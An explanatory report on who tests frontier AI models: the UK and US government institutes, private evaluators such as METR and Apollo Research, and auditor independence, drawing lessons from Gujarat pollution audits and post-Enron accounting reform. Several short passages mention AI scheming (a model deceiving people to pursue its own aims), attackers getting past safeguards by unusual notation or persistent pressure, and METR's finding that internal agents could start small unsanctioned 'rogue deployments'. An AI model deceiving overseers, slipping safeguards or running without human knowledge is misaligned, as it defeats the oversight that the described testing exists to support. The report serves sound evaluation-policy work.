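# Government-funded evaluators and independent auditors of frontier AI

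## Who tests frontier AI models, and what the terms mean

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Google's Gemini 4. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best, so a model can drop out of the class without changing. The paper defines the frontier by capability rather than computing power or money spent because capability is more directly related to risk.

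AI companies test their models for dangers before release. Since 2023 governments have done so too, and a small number of firms and non-profits outside government and the AI companies do similar work. One danger is that a model that can find faults in software can help a criminal exploit them, as well as help the software's owner fix them. A model that knows a lot about biology may help someone make a weapon. Some experts also worry that people could lose control of a very capable system.

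### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. When the British government set up its testing institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four subjects for early evaluations: abilities that a malicious person could use, effects on society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of safeguards and security, and abilities that might let a system escape human control.

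Verification is narrower and means confirming whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit draws on both activities. In an audit, an outsider uses non-public information to check whether a company's claims and practices meet a stated standard.

To see the difference, suppose a company has a written rule that it will release a model capable of breaking into a defended corporate network only after its security team has tested and approved the safeguards. An evaluator builds a simulated network, has the model try to break in, and records how often it succeeds and how far it gets. The result, such as full control of the network in six out of ten attempts, is a fact about the model.

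An auditor checks whether a company followed the rules that apply to it. For example, an auditor might check whether the company ran the test its own policy requires on the version it released, and whether the security team approved the release or a manager overruled it to meet a launch date. This takes internal records and interviews with staff, and may not require any contact with the model. Passing an audit doesn't show that a model is harmless, since a company can follow every rule and still release a model that can break into networks, or skip its tests and release a harmless one. An audit is also only as meaningful as the standard it checks against, which is why Brundage and colleagues insist that auditing needs meaningful safety standards.

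They want audits to cover the whole company, including models used only internally, since those can do harm without reaching a customer. They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and judge the top two not yet feasible, so this kind of auditing is still more a goal than an established practice. Leading AI companies have nonetheless promised the White House independent external audits, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

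Most readers see the results of this testing in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results at release. The developer writes the card but often includes outsiders' findings. For example, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that the British institute found.

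### Three kinds of evaluator

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the first to test their own models, and they pay for the work themselves. An internal team usually starts by checking whether the model has crossed a capability threshold that the company set in advance, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These teams know the model best, but their employer also has the strongest interest in releasing it.

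Private evaluators are firms and non-profits that belong to neither the developer nor the government. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well models can carry out AI research on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model deceives people while pursuing its own aims. Private evaluators get their money from donors or from fees, which the company being assessed may pay.

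Public evaluators are government-funded bodies. The two most prominent in testing frontier models are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, a centre within the US Commerce Department. According to Transformer, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Both test models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. In May 2026 CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. In October a British minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. By the definitions above, this work is evaluation rather than auditing, because neither AISI's founding paper nor CAISI's description of its own tasks includes checking whether a company obeys its own safety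 policy.

### What outside testing is for

The fullest list of reasons to bring in an outside assessor comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives third-party assessment three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The outsider may rerun the developer's tests, usually only the most important ones, such as a test on which the company reports that its model fell just short of a dangerous level of skill at AI research. Or the outsider may examine a test's design and ask, for example, whether a set of questions about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only a general knowledge of microbiology. A third method is to read the developer's whole argument, from the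 test results to the conclusion that release is acceptable, and look for weak steps. Each method has limits. Rerunning a test requires a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which outsiders often cannot get. Reviewing a test's design will not reveal mistakes in how the test was run. Reading the company's documents shows how it planned its safeguards, which may not be how they work.

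Robustness means checking whether the developer's conclusions hold up under different methods. The Forum gives METR and Apollo Research as examples, since both use tests they devised themselves. Another form is adversarial testing, in which people attack the safeguards as a criminal would. They may write the name of a chemical in an unusual notation that the filters miss, or keep pressing over a long conversation until the model stops refusing. A result is more credible when independent testers reach it by different methods. But a failed attack proves little if the attacker was unskilled, and the Forum concedes that even expert teams may miss a new way past the safeguards.

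Supplementation means that an outsider provides skills the developer lacks, or extra staff during a busy period. For example, a biosecurity specialist might work out how a real attacker would proceed and write a test based on that. The Forum considers outside assessment particularly useful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a company may have neither the data nor the expertise.

These functions differ in who has to trust the outsider. When a company brings in a biologist for internal work, only the company has to trust the biologist. Confirmation and robustness are much less useful if only the company believes the results. In the Forum's account, developers also decide when to engage an outsider and how deeply. The account omits a purpose that matters a good deal to governments, which is to learn for themselves what the models can do. The British founding paper argued that a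 government can make effective AI policy only if it understands the technology better than it did in 2023. A public evaluator therefore reports to the government as well as to the developer.

### How the public bodies arose

Britain set up AISI in November 2023, the month it hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. AISI replaced the temporary Frontier AI Taskforce and was originally called the AI Safety Institute. The government described it as the first state-backed organisation focused on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest. The government argued that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, with no common standard, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results.

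The United States followed with its own AI Safety Institute, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* dates it to 2023, under President Biden. The OECD names Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore among the countries that later modelled theirs on the British institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten countries besides the UK have similar organisations, many of which had British help.

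Both of the original institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February, according to its *Fourth progress report*. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the American one as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. In autumn 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its assessments from before the change carry the more familiar abbreviation CAISI. AISI has kept its name, but the Prime Minister broke up the ministry that ran it in July 2026, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

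Neither AISI nor CAISI approves or bans models. The British institute's founding paper says that AISI is not a regulator, does not declare any system "safe", and is not responsible for decisions to release one. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a power to stop dangerous development among the gaps in British safeguards. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains that they wanted a new regulator, separate from AISI, to hold that power. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the US center as a contact point for industry that makes voluntary agreements and helps to write voluntary standards. The US government can still block a model. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's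 Mythos and Fable, but according to Transformer, CAISI had only a peripheral part in that decision, and no company or federal agency is legally required to heed its findings.

### Trust of its own, or gaps to fill

AISI and CAISI cannot order developers to change their models, so they have to persuade them. Developers have sometimes fixed flaws that the two bodies found before release, as Brundage and colleagues note, without being ordered to. What a public evaluator achieves therefore depends largely on who believes its findings. Can it earn that trust when companies already test their own models and private evaluators check them?

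A public evaluator may earn trust in its own right because it has no model to sell, has no client to keep, and answers to the public. This argument appears in the founding paper's promise of evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". If this is right, a public evaluator is worth having even for tests that others could run equally well.

On the rival, gap-filling view, a public evaluator is justified only where developers and private evaluators cannot or will not test. This view also has support in the founding paper, which reserved national security evaluations for governments because they require very sensitive knowledge, and steered the institute's research towards work that others could not do or were not doing. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* recalls that critics in 2023 feared the institute would duplicate the companies' efforts.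 Brundage and colleagues hold a related view for a different reason. They want a strong private auditing sector partly so that nobody has to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed.

The answers differ when, for example, a developer and a competent private evaluator have both tested a model's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and found them adequate. On the gap-filling view, a further test by a public body wastes public money. If a public evaluator can earn trust of its own, its result should still change what a careful reader believes, and should make that reader hesitate if it contradicts the other two.

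## What makes an evaluator worth trusting

People sometimes trust an evaluator that doesn't deserve it. Investors relied on Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron until Enron's fraud came to light and ruined both companies. One reader, replying to a post on AI risk assessment by Buck of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, said Andersen kept silent because Enron was too big a client to lose. People can also dismiss a careful evaluator because they dislike its funders or its politics.

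An evaluator deserves trust if it rarely passes a dangerous model or fails a safe one. Its audience must decide whether to trust it, usually without being able to check its record. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to provide "justified confidence" even to people who are strongly sceptical of the AI companies.

Under voluntary agreements, developers decide what an outside evaluator gets to see, so they have to trust it with their secrets. The European think tank interface asks the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI, to build a network of assessors with whom developers feel confident sharing information.

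Officials and legislators look for ties to the industry. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for such ties and for links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement prominent in AI safety. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, but this hasn't satisfied the critics, who also object to friendships, marriages and job moves.

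Customers, investors and insurers want to know about the specific product they are buying, funding or insuring. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, notes that major insurers are trying to exclude AI risks from corporate policies because the legal position is so unpredictable. Other governments have to decide whether to rely on a foreign institute's findings or repeat the work, and their voters may distrust the institute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries in which a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% the United States and 27% China. The survey asked about regulation rather than testing, but an American institute's findings would probably meet some of the same distrust abroad.

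### Whom people want to test AI

A 2025 Gallup survey asked US adults who should test AI systems for safety before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. The shares add up to well over 100%, so many people wanted more than one kind of tester. The term "independent experts" is also broad, and respondents may have pictured university scientists, a firm like METR or a government laboratory.

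When pollsters ask Americans to choose between the government and AI companies on safety, many more choose the government. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 US adults, taken in June 2026 during the government's dispute with Anthropic over a new model. If the government and an AI company disagree about safety, 49% would give the government the final say and 15% the company. When asked whom they trusted more to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government and 14% Anthropic, so more than half chose neither. In the same poll, 89% wanted the law to require independent third-party review of the most powerful models.

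The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a similar lead among 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026. They supported government safety testing by 59% to 23%, with support higher among Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%). The institute is an advocacy group, and its question mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks, which may have raised support. The question also included the critics' argument that testing could slow American AI and give the government too much influence over private companies. It did not offer independent experts as an alternative.

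Opinion is more divided when surveys offer more options. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 US adults who should decide how it develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked in the top three, and AI companies ranked fourth. For *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, the non-profit Just Capital asked 1,000 US adults in August 2026 who should monitor AI safety. Only 23% chose the most popular answer, a federal agency like the one that approves medicines. Another 18% chose an industry coalition, and 20% were not sure.

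Americans may prefer the government to the companies without having much confidence in either. Gallup (2026) found in June that 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, 27% in the presidency and 9% in Congress. Most respondents to a CBS News poll in May doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI. Which party's supporters are more doubtful also changes with the party in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February, a year into President Trump's second term, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI.

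The gap between wanting state action and trusting the state is even wider in Britain. *UK Compass*, a December 2025 survey with a weighted base of 2,774 adults, found that 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, but 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. *UK AI Compass*, a summary of the same research, reports that 78% wanted AISI "or similar" to have real powers over AI safety. Parker reports a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, in which 82% of 1,928 UK adults supported mandatory safety testing and 89% thought independent regulation important, but 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) describes an earlier survey of 3,513 UK residents. NatCen reports that 58% of them wanted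 an independent regulator to ensure that AI is safe.

These polls measure whom people would like to trust, and few respondents can have compared the work of AISI with that of METR or OpenAI. They suggest that a public evaluator starts with more trust than the companies, but not with more than independent experts, and people who distrust the government may also distrust an evaluator it funds. A public body that people saw as independent of ministers might do better in a poll than "the government" does, but only if it really were independent.

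### Five conditions

Whether an evaluator deserves trust depends on five conditions: independence, access, competence, publication and consequences. The first four correspond to principles that Brundage and colleagues set for auditors. Bogen's *Assessing AI* (2025), a study for the US digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, shows the need for consequences most clearly.

An evaluator is independent when nobody with a stake in the result controls the evaluation. Bogen asks whether the developer decides which systems the assessor examines, what questions the assessor may ask, and whether the findings are published. An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still fail all three tests. Governments can also exert control, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence.

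An evaluator needs enough access to answer the question it is investigating. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still rely on public information and products anyone can use. With only this access, an evaluator can find out whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, but not whether the company left an embarrassing test out of its report.

Competence is hard to achieve because the science of testing is young. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that the problem grows as testers move from a single model to a system with tools, and then to several AI agents working together, because each step adds new sources of variation. A competent evaluator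 therefore has to know how far its results generalize beyond the test.

Publication lets readers check the work, and how much they need to see depends on the kind of claim. Buck separates generating facts from judging evidence. If a tester reports that it broke through a model's safeguards in three hours, readers only have to believe that the tester isn't lying. When a reviewer reads a company's confidential files and concludes that the risk is low, readers must also trust the reviewer's judgement without seeing the evidence behind it. Bogen asks assessors to disclose their methods, assumptions and the version they examined, and to decide before a test what result would worry them. Brundage and colleagues want findings to carry an expiry condition, because a change to the model or the software around it can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

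The last condition, consequences, means that somebody acts on a bad result. Bogen observes that almost every goal people set for assessment depends on it pushing institutions to reduce the risks it finds, though people differ widely on where that pressure will come from. It could come from a regulator, a customer, an insurer or embarrassment, and sometimes there is none. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

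An evaluator can meet four of these conditions and still be useless. A national institute might have secure public funding, excellent staff, a duty to publish everything and a law that blocks any model it fails. But suppose the developer sends it a copy of a new model made six weeks before release, then trains the model further and makes it much better at breaking into computer networks. The institute tests its copy carefully, finds little danger and publishes a pass. Its report is accurate, but about a version that no customer will ever use. If the institute had the right copy but no law to block the release, it could find the danger and publish it in full, and the company could still release the model on schedule.

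The conditions can also conflict. Developers share more with an evaluator that publishes less, and Buck notes that ratings which compare companies give them more to lose by sharing information. If a company refuses access, the evaluator can give its best guess, which lets a company with something to hide gain by staying silent, or mark the company down, which may lead insiders who know more to dismiss the rating. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies on safety, marked Google down on security because Google disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind employees found the rating less credible as a result.

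### What a pass is worth

A little arithmetic shows why the quality of a tester matters so much. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 models are unsafe, so an untested model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A strict tester passes 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. It passes 760 of the 800 safe models and 60 of the 200 unsafe ones, or 820 in all. A model that passes therefore has a 60 in 820 chance of being unsafe, or about 7%.

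Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and a lenient tester passes 98% of the safe models and 80% of the unsafe ones. It passes 784 safe models and 160 unsafe ones, so about 17% of the 944 models it approves are unsafe. A reader learns very little from its approval, which lowers the chance that a model is unsafe only from 20% to about 17%.

A failure, unlike a pass, is useful evidence even from a tester who rarely fails models. The strict tester fails 140 unsafe models and 40 safe ones, so a failure raises the chance that a model is unsafe to about 78%. The lenient tester fails only 40 unsafe models and 16 safe ones, but the chance after a failure is still about 71%. For the same reason, a developer's admission that its own model is dangerous is more credible than its assurance that the model is safe.

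A second tester helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose another strict tester examines the same models and its errors are independent of the first tester's. Of the models the first tester passed, it also passes 722 of the 760 safe ones (95%) and 18 of the 60 unsafe ones (30%). A model that passes both tests then has about a 2% chance of being unsafe (18 in 740). If the second tester makes exactly the same errors as the first, it passes the same 820 models and the chance stays at 7%.

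| Result | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| No test | 20% |
| Pass from a lenient tester | 17% |
| Pass from a strict tester | 7% |
| Passes from two strict testers with the same errors | 7% |
| Passes from two strict testers with independent errors | 2% |
| Failure from a lenient tester | 71% |
| Failure from a strict tester | 78% |

In practice, different evaluators' errors are partly correlated. Two teams that use the same published questions, or receive the same outdated copy of a model, will tend to miss the same things.

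The result also depends on how common unsafe models are. If only 2% of models were unsafe, nearly four in five of those the strict tester failed would actually be safe, and developers would have good reason to complain about a body that could block releases.

Readers can't look up a tester's error rates, because they seldom find out which models were unsafe, so they have to judge the tester by conditions they can observe. A conflict of interest, poor access to the model, or a lack of skill is a reason to suspect that a tester passes too many unsafe models. Publication lets outsiders look for mistakes. Attaching consequences to a tester's findings doesn't change how likely they are to be correct, but it determines whether anyone uses them.

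### The two arguments, premise by premise

The argument that a public evaluator can earn trust of its own runs as follows.

1. *Developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own models.* Few people dispute this. A commenter whom NTIA's *Independent evaluations* quotes, in a report from a US Commerce Department agency, called it "a clear conflict of interest" for developers to certify their own software. The section "Independence from the company" looks at how much of the conflict remains once outsiders come in.
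2. *Auditors whom developers choose and pay share part of that conflict.* The essay in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this case against several current bills. "Independence from the company" tests it against the evidence on auditors' pay.
3. *A state body has no sales to protect.* This is true as far as it goes, but a government may want its own country's companies to win, or may have quarrelled with one of them. "Independence from politics" asks whether political pressure takes the place of commercial pressure.
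4. *Therefore a public evaluator's verdict carries extra weight.*

The conclusion also assumes that the public body sees enough of the model and has the skill to find what is wrong with it. If either assumption is false, an honest institute could be as lenient as a conflicted auditor because it misses problems. "Access to models" examines the first assumption and "Competence" the second.

The gap-filling argument starts from the cost of public testing.

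1. *Skilled testers and public money are scarce.* A month that a public team spends repeating someone else's test is a month it can't spend on something new. "Competence" compares what public evaluators have achieved with what others have found.
2. *Developers and private evaluators can do most tests at least as well.* The AI Frontiers essay sets out the usual reasons, though its own quarrel is with the way private verifiers get paid. Agencies understand the models less well than the people who build them, while private verifiers are closer to the technology and face competition. "Competence" tests the claim about skill. "Competition between evaluators" tests whether rivalry raises standards or lets developers shop for a lenient auditor.
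3. *Better rules can cure the private evaluators' conflicts.* The AI Frontiers essay favours compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own money behind the assessment of risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. "Independence from the company" and "Laws and bills that combine public and private testing" consider such remedies.
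4. *Some tests need secrets or powers that only a state has.* "Work that only a government body can do" examines how large this group is.
5. *Therefore a public evaluator should do those tests and leave the rest to others.*

Both sides can accept that developers are conflicted and that some work belongs to the state. They disagree mainly about how good private testing is or could become. If a model has passed tests by its developer and a private evaluator, and both testers are lenient with independent errors, the chance that the model is dangerous is still about 14%. A further pass from a strict public evaluator, whose errors are also independent, cuts it to about 5%. If the first two testers are strict instead, their passes bring the chance down to about 2%, and the public evaluator's pass lowers it to just under 1%. On those numbers, the gap-filling view looks sensible for models whose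 failures would do modest harm. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, removing that last percentage point may justify the extra evaluation. If the public evaluator instead fails a model that two strict testers have passed, the chance of danger rises from about 2% to about 26%.

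## Independence from the company: private auditors and who pays them

An evaluator is financially independent of a developer if its income does not depend on what it reports about that developer's models. Fees from the developer, shares in it, or the hope of a future consulting contract can compromise this independence.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still not be independent, because the developer may control its methods or the publication of its findings, as Bogen's questions about independence imply. Evaluators who used to work for the developer, or would like to, may also judge it too leniently. A developer's right to approve reports can mislead readers even when every report is honest. If a university team with a public grant tests ten models and the developers block the three most unfavorable reports, the other seven may all be accurate, but readers will think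 the models are safer than they are.

Independent staff are hard to find in such a small field. Many of the people who understand frontier models best own shares in the companies that build them, and those who leave a privately held company often can't sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding all these shareholders would leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They would still let recent employees of AI companies help with narrow technical tasks.

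### How private evaluators support themselves

Most private evaluators are funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR refuses developers' money and relies on donations. It also turns down gifts from frontier companies' employees and, according to its *Featured Research* page, takes no payment from anyone for assessing risks. Its rule on employees used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, described a policy of accepting some donations from them, but not from senior decision-makers and never for as much as half of METR's funding.

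METR has enough funding to be strict. Its *Updates* page reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. AISI is one of METR's donors, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help, so two public bodies help to finance the best-known private evaluator.

METR accepts significant free use of the companies' models. If a developer withdrew it, METR could probably afford to pay for publicly sold models, but it could not buy access to unreleased models or internal records. It could also keep testing models that anyone can download, as it did with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without either company's involvement.

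Other evaluators would lose different things if developers shut them out. Buck says that Redwood Research could survive because it doesn't depend much on official relations with developers. Apollo Research, which had an estimated 15 to 20 staff in late 2025, would lose early access to new models, but Buck says the findings of its scheming tests don't depend on company secrets. Gray Swan is a start-up that earns money by testing safeguards, so it may lose revenue as well as access if a developer drops it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, may be more exposed to a single donor than to any developer. Its *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone.

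Established security auditors, whose clients pay them, are moving into the field too. One of them, Schellman, already sells AI assurance. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed an accord promising the White House outside assessments. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), criticises the accord in *Schellman CEO* because it does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then approve them. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), worries that firms that do the job properly will lose business to cheaper ones that don't. Both auditors would probably benefit from rules that favour established firms, but this kind of price competition does occur in other industries.

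### Who can stop a report

METR has published an unusually frank account of how much say companies had over its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them hard to shut down.

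None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project without the public learning of it. Companies could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

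METR took no money from the companies, but it says that its need for good working relationships with them affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and dropped some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators across the field as facing the same pressure, because they need developers' goodwill to get access to the next model.

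### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from a two-year experiment on factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

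Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in air and waste water, and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and they couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of only about 24,000 ($480) for an audit, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

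The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 in the old one. Under the new system, a plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges', and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

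Under the old system, the regulator learned very little from the audits. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good, but the colleges found only 19% in that range.

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. But 39% of the particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings, so some cheating or carelessness remained. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors choosing the better-paid work.

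The results show how much the reliability of a pass can vary. About 44% of the colleges' readings were over the limit in the old system, and just under 39% in the new one. If auditors never failed a compliant reading, a pass lowered the chance of a violation to 34% in the old system and to about 8% in the new one.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few plants in the old system had extreme readings, and the effect shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest values.

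Since the plants received all the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also doubt that some of the changes would have worked alone. A central fund would help little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements.

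### What carries over to AI

For AI, the most useful finding is that the same audit firms reported more honestly when the plant couldn't replace them. METR already does not accept payment from developers, but a developer can still refuse to work with it again. Paying evaluators from a central fund would not change that, but assigning them to developers would. The evaluation clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would therefore do more for independence if it also decided which evaluator tests which developer.

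For some evaluations, a second team could rerun a fifth of the evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the same model and compare the scores. This would catch invented or careless results. It would be less useful for checking a reviewer's overall judgement of risk, because two honest experts can disagree about that.

Pollution is also easier to measure than the danger of a model. Particle emissions from a chimney have a legal limit and a standard test, but AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent. One competent team may find a dangerous ability that another misses because the first team is better at drawing out the model's abilities.

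Random assignment would also be awkward for frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to assign to hundreds of broadly similar plants, but there are only a few frontier developers, and many evaluators specialise. A lottery might send an expert on deception to test a model's knowledge of pathogens. Developers would also have to show trade secrets to evaluators they had not chosen.

Plants in Gujarat also had good reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. Where nobody can penalise an AI developer, more honest reports may not lead to safer models.

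### Accounting after Enron

American lawmakers took a different approach to conflicted auditors after Enron collapsed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let companies go on choosing and paying their auditors but put those auditors under a private non-profit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides who may audit public companies, inspects the auditors' work, investigates them and imposes fines. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, spoke in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but this did not become law.

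Inspection seems to have improved audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that kept the American inspectors out. Auditors whom the board could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than those it could not inspect. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after the inspection regime began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study was a randomised experiment like the one in Gujarat.

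Auditors can cheat on inspections, however. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly because its staff had used stolen information about which audits the board planned to inspect and had altered past work. In Gujarat, by contrast, the colleges' visits were unannounced. Brundage and colleagues add that accounting still has conflicts of interest and auditors who follow procedures but miss larger problems. The public also expects a clean audit to rule out fraud, which auditors don't promise. They report that making the lead auditor sign the findings did help.

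An inspection board for AI would have less detailed standards to judge audits against than accounting inspectors do. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria of sufficient detail. The small number of developers also makes it hard for auditors to be financially independent. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor with six equal clients would get about 17% of its fees from each, exceeding both limits even if those clients were most of the leading developers.

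### Private auditors under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues want to adapt the accounting model. Private firms and non-profits would carry out most audits. Governments would set minimum standards of independence and competence, accredit or supervise the auditors, and punish negligent ones. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would do much of the supervision under government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

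They doubt governments' expertise and speed largely because most governments, they argue, have trouble hiring and keeping enough specialists who can keep up with frontier models. They also want to spread power. A government already regulates AI companies, enforces the law and makes national security policy, so giving it the main responsibility for audits too would concentrate oversight in one institution. They reject a purely private system because, without public standards and penalties, audits could become a formality.

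Their AI Assurance Levels set out what an auditor needs to see before reaching a given conclusion.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
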